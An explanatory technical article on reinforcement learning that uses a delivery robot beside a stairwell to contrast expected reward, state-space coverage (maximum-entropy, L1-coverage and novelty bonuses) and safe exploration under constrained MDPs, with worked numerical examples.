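# Safe Exploration and State-Space Coverage as Objectives Separate from Reward in Reinforcement Learning

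## What reward, coverage and safety each measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. When the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total reward. Engineers have used the method for board games, Atari games, robot control and cooling data centres.

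Designers often want a reinforcement learning agent to achieve coverage and safe exploration as well as high total reward. Coverage means that the agent sees enough of its surroundings to learn what is there. Safe exploration means that it does no unacceptable harm while it is still learning. Both goals affect where the agent should go while it knows little, and they often conflict. Researchers disagree about how far either one is a separate goal. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward maximisation, safe exploration and intrinsic motivation are all cases of a single optimisation problem, though the field often studies them as separate objectives. Intrinsic motivation here means bonuses that the learning algorithm computes for itself, for example for novelty.

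### A robot and an open stairwell

Suppose a delivery robot without a map must take a parcel from the mail room to an office on the same floor of a building. The short route crosses a landing beside an open stairwell, while the long route follows a west corridor and then a north corridor. After delivering the parcel, the robot goes to a charging dock and stays there. If it falls off the landing into the stairwell, it cannot get out.

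The places are the *states* of the problem. A state holds everything about the present that affects what happens next, so a robot with a weak battery would also need the charge level in its state. The *actions* available in each state are moving in one of four directions and handing over the parcel. The *transitions* are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. On the landing, for example, driving on towards the office works 99 times in 100, and once in 100 a wheel slips and the robot falls. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The *reward* is 10 for handing over the parcel and zero for everything else.

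A parcel that arrives late is worth less, and *discounting* accounts for this by multiplying a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards over a run, and the usual aim is to maximize its expected value. The states, actions, transitions, reward and discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

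With γ = 0.9, the long way takes three moves to the office and earns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The short way takes two moves and earns 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 if the robot arrives, which happens 99% of the time, so its expected return is 8.02. A robot that maximises expected return therefore drives past the stairwell and falls once in every hundred deliveries. The robot has learned correctly, because a fall affects the reward only by preventing the delivery. The short way has the higher expected return until the chance of a slip reaches 10%.

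### Return as a weighted sum of visits

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. Milosevic and Scherf write it as

$$\omega_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p_t(s|\pi)$$

where π(a|s) is the probability that policy π chooses action a in state s, and p_t(s|π) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. There is a simple way to picture the result. Imagine that at every step the run breaks off with probability 1 − γ, here one in ten. The occupancy of a state is then the chance that the robot is there when the run breaks off. For the two routes the shares come out as follows.

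| State | Long way | Short way |
|---|---|---|
| Mail room | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| West corridor | 0.090 | 0 |
| North corridor | 0.081 | 0 |
| Landing | 0 | 0.090 |
| Office | 0.073 | 0.080 |
| Charging dock | 0.656 | 0.722 |
| Bottom of the stairwell | 0 | 0.008 |

The return is the sum of each state's share times its reward, divided by 1 − γ (*Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*, 2023). Only the office has a reward, so the return for the long way is 0.0729 × 10 ÷ 0.1 = 7.29, as before. Some authors define the shares without the factor 1 − γ, so they don't need to divide by it.

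The return is a weighted sum of visits, with the rewards as fixed weights. A visit to the office counts for the same amount however often the robot has been there, and two policies with equal occupancy have equal return. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, with finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid, in which each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. A reward defines a direction in that space, and an optimal policy is one whose occupancy measure lies farthest in that direction. Finding it is a linear programming problem. Working with occupancies in place of policies loses very little, because the occupancy measure determines the policy's choices in every state the policy visits.

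### Coverage, and why random moves do not supply it

Coverage is how fully the agent's experience spans the states and actions that it could reach. Both policies in the table have low coverage, because one never visits the landing and the other never visits the corridors. One can measure coverage by counting the distinct states visited or by computing the entropy of the visits, which is highest when they are spread evenly. Either way, coverage is a property of the whole distribution of visits. Taken literally, full coverage would require the robot to visit even the bottom of the stairwell, since it could reach that state too.

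An agent needs some coverage even if its designer cares only about return. The robot has only estimates, built from its own experience, of how much return each action will bring. If it found the long way first and has a poor estimate for the landing, a *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, will keep taking the corridors and never improve its estimate for the landing. Using current estimates is *exploitation*, and trying something else to improve them is *exploration*, which leaves less time for exploitation.

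The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe the standard version, ε-greedy exploration, which takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly from all actions. They object that the random choice does not depend on how uncertain each action's estimated value is, so a robot that has found the same door locked forty times will keep trying it. They also warn that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states.

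The exponential comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a side corridor runs five squares off the robot's usual path, where the greedy action at every square is to turn back. If we count only the four moves, the robot takes each further step down the corridor with probability 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025. The probability of five such steps in a row is 0.025⁵, or about one in a hundred million.

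*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) measured coverage in an open grid by recording the average number of steps before an agent first visited each square. The agent started at the top centre, and its greedy policy ran straight down to the far wall. With ε at 0.5 or below, the agent hardly ever left a narrow band around that path. Even when every move was random, it took a very long time to reach the bottom corners.

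They do not dismiss ε-greedy, though, because it gives every possible sequence of actions some chance of occurring, and proofs that classical algorithms converge rely on guarantees of that sort. They also point to comparisons in which more elaborate exploration methods did worse than ε-greedy outside the few hard games they were designed for. Still, coverage in the limit is of little use for predicting how much an agent will cover in the time it has.

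ε-greedy does not make exploration safer. On the landing, one of the four directions leads over the edge, so on each crossing there is at least a one-in-forty chance that an exploratory move sends the robot down the stairs, in addition to the risk of a slip. At that rate, the chance of at least one such fall in a hundred crossings is about 92%. Past falls do not lower the rate, because exploratory moves are chosen at random regardless of earlier outcomes. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions".

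Better exploration can make this worse. To widen the narrow band, Dabney and colleagues have the agent draw a random action and repeat it for a random number of steps. This improved exploration across a wide set of tasks, but in the building it also means that a single draw can send a robot over the edge from six squares away. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned that when an exploration strategy sticks to one plan for a long time, a bad plan may do more harm than scattered random moves. Another common approach is to treat untried actions as promising until experience proves otherwise. That doesn't help either, because the robot then gives the stairwell a high score because it has never been down it.

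### Cost, and three demands that are easy to confuse

A *cost* is a numerical signal, separate from the reward, that records harm or risk at each step. For the robot, the cost can be 1 on a step in which it falls and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines cost as a function that assigns each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1. In the most common formulation, called a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a threshold and seeks the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays within it. Without discounting, the short way has an expected cost of 0.01 per delivery and the long way has none. A limit of one fall per thousand deliveries would rule out a policy that always takes the short way.

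People who ask for a "safe agent" may want any of three things. The first is a good final policy, which earns a high return once learning is over. The second is a safe final policy, which keeps within the cost limit from then on. The third is safety throughout learning, which requires the robot to keep within the limit from its first day. A robot that learns to take the short way has a good final policy but an unsafe one. If it falls thirty times before settling on the corridors, it ends with a safe policy but was unsafe while learning. A robot that never leaves the mail room is safe at every stage but makes no deliveries.

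Existing algorithms offer different safety guarantees depending on whether they limit expected total cost or the cost at every step. Wachi and colleagues tabulate representative methods and mark whether theory guarantees safety during training, after convergence, or not at all. They list eighteen algorithms that limit expected total cost and learn by interacting with their environment. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one only for the policy after convergence, and one has a guarantee during training too. Of the eight methods that must keep the cost below a threshold at every step with probability one, seven have a guarantee both during training and after.

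Guarantees that strong require prior knowledge. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) define safe exploration as requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, not just the final one. They consider this almost impossible for an agent that knows nothing about its environment, since it can find out which moves are unsafe only by making them. For the robot, the prior knowledge could be a rough model of how far it rolls after braking.

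Safe exploration is unnecessary if the designer has an accurate simulator of the building, because the robot can fall down simulated stairs any number of times and only the final policy has to be safe. The same is true if the robot can learn from a large set of recorded data. But accurate simulators are rare for robots and vehicles, and a robot first trained in simulation will still encounter things in the real building that the simulator left out.

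### Where the problem was set out

García and Fernández wrote their survey because work on safe reinforcement learning had no agreed classification. They count a method as safe reinforcement learning if it respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify by respecting them in only one of the two. They divide methods mainly into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores.

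Changing what the agent optimises can mean judging a policy by its worst case, subtracting a measure of risk from its return, or setting a constraint. In an example from Matthias Heger, one policy has an expected return one point higher than another's, but its worst outcome is 266 points lower. Maximising expected return selects this policy, while a worst-case criterion rejects it. However, a learning rule built on the worst-case criterion was extremely pessimistic in a test on a simulated cliff.

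The other category of methods leaves the objective unchanged and guides exploration with outside knowledge (initial examples, demonstrations or a teacher's advice) or a measure of risk. For example, the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began its search from copies of error-free teacher policies. The competition scored only performance after learning, but García and Fernández note that starting this way also avoids damage to the machine during learning. They concede that the two categories overlap, since changing an agent's objective also changes how it explores.

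*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought safe exploration to a wider audience as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper groups the problems by what goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking (scoring highly in a way that defeats the designer's purpose) come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight deals with an objective that is impractical to check often. Safe exploration and robustness to unfamiliar conditions concern failures that can happen even when the objective is correct. For safe exploration, the paper gives the example of an office cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Similarly, even if the delivery robot has a large and entirely accurate penalty for falling, without other knowledge it has to fall before it can learn from the penalty.

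According to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", engineers can often rely on a hard-coded rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few possible failures and the designers know them all, but the paper suggests that it probably won't be enough for an agent running a power grid. The alternatives it lists include demonstrations, practice in simulation, free exploration inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, a trusted policy that can undo a mistake, and a human who approves risky actions.

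Amodei and colleagues want exploratory actions not to have bad or irreversible consequences "that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". This goal is looser than the one Yang and colleagues adopt ten years later, which allows no violation at any point in learning. The looser goal permits some harm if the agent learns enough from it. If the robot is cheap and the stairwell is empty, one fall that shows where the edge is might be acceptable.

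## Why no fixed reward produces state-space coverage

Giving the delivery robot a fixed reward for visiting each place it would otherwise skip generally won't make it see the whole building, because return and coverage respond differently to repeated visits. Return is a weighted sum of visits, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. Coverage should grow more slowly the longer the robot has been in a place, since it has already seen most of what is there.

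The usual measure of even coverage is *state entropy*. If a policy spends a share d(s) of its time in state s, its state entropy is

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\,\log d(s)$$

where the logarithm is the natural one. The entropy is zero when the agent spends all its time in one state, and log n when it divides its time evenly among n states. It is also *concave* in the occupancy measure. Blend two different patterns of visits, and the entropy of the blend is higher than the average of the two entropies. For return, the blend scores exactly the average.

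### Two rooms

Suppose an agent starts each run in a doorway between rooms A and B. It picks one and is locked in until the run ends. If it picks A with probability p, then over many runs it spends a fraction p of its time in A. The table compares the entropy of its visits with its average reward per step under two fixed reward functions.

| Share of time in A (p) | Entropy | Reward if A pays 2, B pays 1 | Reward if both pay 1 |
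|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If an agent spends a fraction p of its time in room A and the rest in room B, the entropy of that split is highest at p = 0.5. If the rooms give rewards r_A and r_B, the average reward is r_B + p(r_A − r_B), which is linear in p. The best policy is therefore p = 1 when r_A is larger and p = 0 when r_B is larger. When the rewards are equal, every value of p is optimal, including the even split and never entering room B. No choice of r_A and r_B makes the even split the only optimal policy.

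Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove more generally, in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, that for some environments and some goals of this curved kind, no fixed reward on states and actions has the same optimal policies as the goal. They argue that every reward has an optimum at a corner of the polytope of occupancy measures, where the policy never randomises, but sometimes only a randomising policy maximises entropy.

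The theorem applies only to some environments. In the two-room example, if the agent could walk back and forth, changing rooms at every step would divide its time evenly without randomising, and a fixed reward for each pass through the door would make that policy the only optimal one. But to choose that reward, the designer would already have to know which policy covers the building evenly, which is what an agent exploring an unknown building is meant to find out. The theorem also covers only rewards that depend on nothing but the present state and action. A reward that depends on the record of past visits can be higher for places the agent has rarely visited, and nearly all the methods below use one.

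### Maximum-entropy exploration

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single fixed reward with a sequence of rewards. Its algorithm needs two subroutines: an estimator that measures how often a policy visits each state, and a planner that finds a good policy for any given reward. The planner can be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The method starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats four steps.

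1. Estimate the share of time that the current mixture of policies spends in each state.
2. Set each state's reward to the slope of the entropy at those shares. Up to a constant this is −log d(s), so rarely visited states pay more.
3. Have the planner find a policy that maximises this reward.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight, and scale down the older weights to make room for it.

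To run the mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of each run and follows it to the end. For a state with no visits, −log d(s) would be infinite, so the algorithm adds a small constant to every share before taking the logarithm.

In the two rooms, suppose the first policy picks room A nine times in ten and each new policy gets a weight of 0.1. The reward is then −log 0.9 = 0.105 in room A and −log 0.1 = 2.303 in room B. The planner returns "always B", and adding it to the mixture lowers the share of time in A to 0.81. Room B still has the higher reward, so the planner keeps returning "always B", and the share falls to 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.48. Room A is now visited less than room B, so the planner switches to "always A" and the share rises to 0.53. After that, the share swings around one half, with the entropy above 0.691. A smaller weight for new policies would make the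 swings smaller and the approach slower.

This is why the bonus has to keep changing. If the designer froze it after the first round, the planner would return "always B" in every later round. Freezing it when the share is exactly one half does not help either, because both rooms then give a reward of 0.693 and every policy is optimal. Each reward only determines the direction in which the planner corrects the mixture, and the even coverage comes from the accumulated corrections.

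Adjusting a single policy's action probabilities to raise the entropy is simpler than using a mixture, but it is not reliable in general. Entropy is concave in the visits, but Hazan and colleagues give a six-state example in which it is not concave in the policy. The chance of reaching a state two moves away is a product of two choice probabilities, so averaging two policies' choices at each state does not average their visits, whereas drawing one of the policies for each whole run does. One can then convert a good mixture into a single policy with the same occupancy by taking each action in each state as often as the mixture does.

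Hazan and colleagues prove that, when the number of states is finite, the method comes within any chosen distance ε of the highest achievable entropy, even if the agent doesn't know the transitions at the start. Their bound on the number of runs contains a term proportional to the cube of the number of states divided by ε⁶, so doubling the number of states multiplies that term by 8 and halving ε multiplies it by 64. Their experiments are small and compare the method only with random actions. In one, as the mixture of policies grew, a simulated walking robot called Ant reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time.

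*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) points out that using a mixture also requires the agent to store every past policy and rerun the current mixture in each round to estimate its visits. Some methods reduce this work by computing the bonus from the latest policy alone, but their results oscillated in the paper's experiments. In the two-room example, the bonus sends the agent to B after "always A" and back to A after "always B". To make these methods converge, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni had to blend each new reward slowly into the previous one.

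Their algorithm, EVE, solves for a policy and its state visits together. It looks for a reward equal to −log of how often each state is visited by the policy that is optimal for that reward. In each round, a penalty for departing from a reference policy makes the optimal policy unique and randomised. The algorithm then updates the reference until the penalty vanishes. They tested EVE on a grid world with a cliff that sends the agent back to the start. It came close to the highest possible entropy, and it reached a higher entropy in fewer iterations than the older methods. Its policy was far from uniform, because the agent has to steer away from the cliff to keep exploring.

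EVE also drops discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, as for the delivery robot, visits more than about ten steps away count for little, so a discounted sum is an odd measure of how well an agent has covered a large building. But EVE in its present form requires deterministic moves, which rules out a robot whose wheel slips even once in a hundred crossings. In the test, EVE also received the transition matrix in advance.

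### A game between a policy and its rewards

Zahavy and colleagues show that the changing bonus is an instance of something more general. Write f for the quantity to minimise, which here is the negative of the entropy. For any convex f, minimising it over occupancy measures d is equivalent to solving

$$\min_{d}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)$$

where λ is a list of costs, one for each pair of state and action, and f* (the *Fenchel conjugate* of f) is a correction that depends only on the costs. This is a two-player game. The policy player chooses where to spend time and tries to make the total small. The cost player sets the costs and tries to make it large. Once the costs are fixed, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ.

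For the two rooms, the correction is log(e^{λ_A} + e^{λ_B}). If the cost player sets both costs to zero, the total is −0.693 whatever the policy player does. But if the policy player spends 90% of its time in room A, the cost player can raise the total to −0.325 by choosing λ_A = log 0.9 and λ_B = log 0.1. Only an even split keeps the total from rising above −0.693 for every choice of costs. Reversing the signs of the costs that exploit the 90% policy gives the bonuses of 0.105 and 2.303 from the first round of the maximum-entropy algorithm.

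Zahavy and colleagues show that the maximum-entropy algorithm is a special case of the game, in which the cost player chooses the best costs against the average of all past policies and the policy player responds with an optimal policy for the current costs. Other choices for the two players give known algorithms for imitating an expert and for respecting cost limits. They also show that, with suitable algorithms for both players, the average of the first K policies comes within a constant times 1/√K of the optimum.

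So the title of their paper and its first lemma do not contradict each other. Reward is enough in the sense that any program that can maximise reward can do the work of finding the policies. It is not enough to state the goal. The goal is in f, from which the cost player computes a new reward each round, and anyone who keeps only the last reward has lost it. The output also has to be the average, because the last policy can be as lopsided as "always A". (Whether every goal can be written as a reward, the claim known as the reward hypothesis, comes up in the next section.)

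### Which kind of coverage

Entropy is one choice of f among many, and it rewards evenness, which is not quite the same as reaching many states. Suppose a building has ten rooms. A robot that divides its time evenly among five of them and never enters the others has an entropy of log 5 = 1.61. A second robot that spends 60% of its time in one room and divides the rest evenly among the other nine has a lower entropy, 1.55, even though it visits every room.

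A *worst-case* measure is based on the least visited state and would give the second robot a much better score. But the score can depend entirely on a state that hardly matters. Suppose the building has a cupboard that is nearly always locked, so no policy gets inside on more than one run in a thousand. Every policy then has a very low worst-case score, which barely reflects how well the policy covers the rest of the building.

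Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose a measure that takes account of what is reachable. They call it *L1-coverage*. For a mixture of policies m it is

$$\Psi(m) = \sup_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{m}(s,a) + \varepsilon\, d^{\pi}(s,a)}\right]$$

and lower is better. Here d^π and d^m are the occupancies of a rival policy π and of the mixture at a given step of the run. The fraction measures how much more often the rival is in a given place than the mixture is. The formula averages that ratio over the places the rival itself goes, and then takes the rival for which the average is largest. The small constant ε stops the ratio from growing without limit.

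In the two rooms, the relevant rivals are "always A" and "always B". If ε is close to zero, the even split scores about 2, while a mixture that spends 90% of its time in A scores about 10, because "always B" is in room B ten times as often as the mixture. The locked cupboard has little effect on the score, because a rival that tries the door on every run gets inside only twice as often as a mixture that tries it on half of its runs.

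Amortila and colleagues prove that if this score is low, data gathered by the mixture is enough to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward supplied afterwards. This guarantee, which is the aim of reward-free exploration, is the reason to prefer the score. The amount of data needed grows polynomially with the score. Known guarantees for maximum entropy cover only problems with a modest, finite number of states, and the researchers suspect that entropy is too weak an objective for anything much more general.

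To find a good mixture, they again use a changing reward. The reward for each state and action is a fraction whose denominator adds up the visits of all the policies found so far, so it falls as the mixture covers that state and action. They tested this on MountainCar, a standard task where a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The state is the car's position and velocity, which they divided into 132 cells, and every run started near the bottom of the valley. They used Hazan and colleagues' code with the same planner, network and settings, and changed only the reward.

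Over ten runs, L1-coverage reached about twice as many cells as either maximum-entropy exploration or random actions, and it was the only one of the three to climb both hills. Yet the maximum-entropy mixture had the higher entropy, as did the robot that stayed in five rooms. Amortila and colleagues suggest that entropy may not be the best proxy for exploration.

The caution is right because the experiment covers only one two-dimensional problem, and the cell count treats a cell as fully covered even if the car passed through it only once. The maximum-entropy code is also not a strong baseline, as another entropy method had already beaten it on MountainCar. But the experiment shows that pursuing the two goals can produce different results in practice, even with the same planner and settings.

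A designer need not pick one measure once and for all. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, arrange several of them along a single dial, ρ. In their family of objectives, the bonus for a pair of state and action is

$$\left(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{d(s,a)}\right)^{\rho}$$

where d is the share of visits so far and μ is a weight that the designer chooses. With ρ = 1, the objective is to match the visits to the weights, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With ρ = 2, it becomes an average of how under-visited the pairs are, and as ρ grows without limit it approaches worst-case coverage. In the two rooms, with equal weights and 90% of the time in A, room B pays 9 times as much as room A at ρ = 1 and 81 times as much at ρ = 2.

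The weights let the designer send the agent where learning is hardest. If μ reflects how unpredictable each action's outcome is, then ρ = 2 minimises the average error in the agent's estimates of the transitions. However, every weight must be positive, and the objective falls without limit as the visits to any pair approach zero. A designer can therefore give the bottom of the stairwell a tiny weight, but no weight in this family lets the robot avoid it entirely. Gu and colleagues also assume that the transitions are known and that the agent can get from any state to any other, but the stairwell violates the second assumption.

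### Estimating entropy when no state repeats

All of these methods require knowing how often the agent visits each state. Counting is useless for a robot that sees through a camera, because no two images are exactly alike, so each state is visited only once. Dividing the states into cells works for MountainCar, but the number of cells multiplies with each added dimension. For Ant, whose state has 29 dimensions, Hazan and colleagues reduced the state to seven numbers before counting.

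Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, avoid counting by measuring distances. Their algorithm, MEPOL, takes a sample of N visited states and draws the smallest sphere around each one that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. Where the agent goes often, the samples crowd together and the spheres are small. The estimate of the entropy is

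$$\hat H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{N V_i}{k} + \text{constant}$$

where V_i is the volume of the sphere around sample i and the constant depends only on k. If the agent confined itself to half the space it had been using, every sphere would have half the volume and the estimate would fall by log 2 = 0.693, the same as the loss from giving up one of two equal rooms.

MEPOL then adjusts a neural-network policy to raise this estimate, in steps small enough that samples from the old policy remain informative about the new one. It produces a single policy, which suits a robot that works continuously and never restarts, so it has no chance to draw a new policy from a mixture. On MountainCar, MEPOL covered the state space evenly and clearly beat the maximum-entropy code of Hazan and colleagues. Because it uses direct hill-climbing, it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, though it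 did well in these tests.

Mutti and colleagues also assume that under every policy the agent can keep returning to every part of the environment, which they say excludes dangerous states. Their method is therefore for environments where nothing the agent does is irreversible, which may not be true for a robot near a stairwell.

Measuring distance is also difficult with images, because two photographs of one corridor, taken a metre apart, can differ in almost every pixel. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes the common solution, which is to pass each observation through an encoder, a network that turns it into a short list of numbers called a code, and to measure distances between codes. Some methods train the encoder, while others, such as RE3, keep its random initial settings. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information*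 (2026) reports that RE3 explores competitively without an additional trained model. With either kind of encoder, the agent covers the space of codes, so if two different rooms have nearly the same code, it gets little or no exploration reward for visiting the second.

When there are several robots, each can try to vary its own observations, or the team can try to vary what it sees jointly. The joint version rules out the robots touring the building in a convoy, but with it each robot's contribution is hard to work out.

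### Novelty bonuses, and what noise does to them

Most practical systems add a *novelty bonus* to the reward instead of estimating entropy. The simplest is 1/√N for a state that the agent has visited N times. Like the entropy bonus, it is larger for neglected states and changes as the agent moves around, but it also fades as visits accumulate. After 900 visits to room A and 100 to room B, the bonuses are 0.033 and 0.1. After 9,000 and 1,000 visits, they are about a third of that, while the entropy bonus, −log d(s), is unchanged because each room's share of visits is the same. Fading is convenient when the agent also has a task to do, since the task reward gradually comes to dominate.

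When states do not repeat, the algorithm needs a substitute for N. One is a *pseudo-count*, an effective number of visits inferred from how much a predictive model's probability for an observation rises after training on that observation once more. Another option is to train a network to predict the agent's next observation and use the prediction error as the bonus. The error is larger in unfamiliar places, so it serves as a measure of novelty.

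The substitution fails when something stays unpredictable. If a screen in the lobby shows random pictures, the robot's predictions of the next picture never improve, so the bonus never fades and the robot stays and watches. Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes it to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of experience and shrinks as it learns. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and no amount of data removes it. Prediction error includes both. The randomness may occur regardless of what the agent does, or the agent may be able to cause it, for example by holding the screen's remote control.

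Maximising entropy does not prevent this problem. If the lobby screen shows 1,000 different pictures and the picture is part of the state, the lobby counts as 1,000 states, while the other six places in the building count as one each. A robot that divided its time evenly among all 1,006 states would spend more than 99% of it in the lobby. Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge that EVE is not suited to such cases.

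Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that this is not merely a failure of training by asking what an agent would do if it maximised each bonus perfectly. They say that one policy has learned strictly more than another if someone with only the first policy's records could simulate the records the second would have produced, whichever possible world is the real one, and the reverse is impossible.

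Viteri and colleagues' main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays dark. *Play* keeps the display running, and it answers button presses with partly random digits and colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, so play teaches it nothing that inspection does not, but play gives it more varied observations. With the count bonus they analyse, every optimal policy over 64 steps or more chooses play. Bonuses for surprising observations lead to the same choice at every discount factor. For state entropy they use a separate three-state example, in which the best policy picks an uninformative random state and stays there.

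Rewarding learning works better. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* monitors learning progress and gives the agent a bonus when its predictions improve. Its predictions about the screen never improve, so it earns no bonus there. *Information gain* is a similar bonus that rewards changes in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. On the alarm problem, an agent rewarded for information gain chooses inspection at every discount factor. Viteri and colleagues also prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each one a nonzero initial probability, a policy that learns strictly more always has a higher total information gain.

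The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many worlds. In the alarm problem, an agent that listens for long enough becomes almost certain whether the alarm will ring, so every policy collects the same two bits in the long run. Without discounting, the bonus therefore no longer distinguishes inspection from play. The measure of belief change also matters. In another example, the agent can learn four facts at once or three of them one at a time, and two plausible measures favour learning the three because the small changes of belief add up to more than the single large change.

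These results assume that the agent calculates its beliefs exactly, but real agents only approximate them. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) tested several bonuses on Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model. The agent first practised in four environments with no task reward. Information gain improved exploration in deterministic environments but had trouble when walls and obstacles changed at random, where it should have outperformed cruder bonuses. The novelty bonus produced the least varied observations and actions.

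The best results generally came from combining information gain with *empowerment*, a bonus for being in situations where the agent's actions strongly influence what it observes next. The combination usually did at least as well as either bonus alone. It does not always work, because empowerment can also distract the agent. In the alarm problem, the display responds to the buttons, so an agent that maximises empowerment also chooses to play.

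## Why a safety limit differs from a penalty in the reward

The simplest way to make the delivery robot careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it falls. The result is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning instead keeps harm in a separate cost signal and sets a limit on it. There are limits that no fixed penalty can reproduce, although a high enough penalty and a low enough limit both keep the robot away from the stairs.

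### The constrained problem

With a cost function c and a limit d, the problem in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is to find

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le d$$

where V_r(π) is the expected return of policy π and V_c(π) is its expected total cost, with or without discounting. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Some authors write the cost as a second reward that must stay above a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

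Expected cost, like expected return, is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state-action pair, so a limit on cost cuts the polytope of occupancy measures along a hyperplane. The cut creates new corners partway along the edges between the original ones. The best policy within the limit is often at one of these new corners, where policies choose some actions at random, unlike those at the original corners.

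The short way causes one fall per hundred deliveries, so a limit of one fall per thousand lets the robot take the short way on at most one delivery in ten. Taking it that often gives an expected return of 0.1 × 8.02 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 7.36, the highest possible within the limit.

### A limit that no weight reproduces

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example that can be solved by hand. An agent starts in a left state or a right state. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 under both a main reward and a second reward. On the left it can stay, which earns 0 under both, or move right, which earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. The limit requires the expected second reward to be at least zero. Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time and the discount factor γ is 0, so only the first action counts.

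If the agent stays with probability p when it starts on the left, its expected main reward is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p. Its expected second reward is −0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 0.8p − 0.6, which reaches zero at p = 0.75. The main reward falls as p rises, so the best policy within the limit stays with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4. An agent that never randomises can meet the limit only by always staying, which earns 0.2, since always moving earns 1 but breaks the limit.

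Suppose the designer drops the limit and adds the second reward to the main one with a fixed weight λ. The combined score is 1 − 0.6λ + 0.8(λ − 1)p, and the best p depends only on whether λ is above or below 1.

| Weight λ | Best policy on the left | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always move | 1.0 | −0.6 (breaks the limit) |
| Exactly 1 | Any | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
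| Above 1 | Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 (more than the limit requires) |

At λ = 1 every policy scores 0.4, so the agent has no reason to prefer the right one. The same thing happened with the two rooms when their rewards were equal. In one sense 1 is the correct weight, because it is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the two rewards trade off at the best policy, but knowing this weight is not enough to find that policy.

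Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, always playing rock has the same expected winnings as any other strategy, but it loses once the opponent adapts. Similarly, p = 0.75 is the only choice that still earns 0.4 if someone can change the weight to exploit the agent's policy. This is why the algorithms in the next section keep adjusting the weight during learning.

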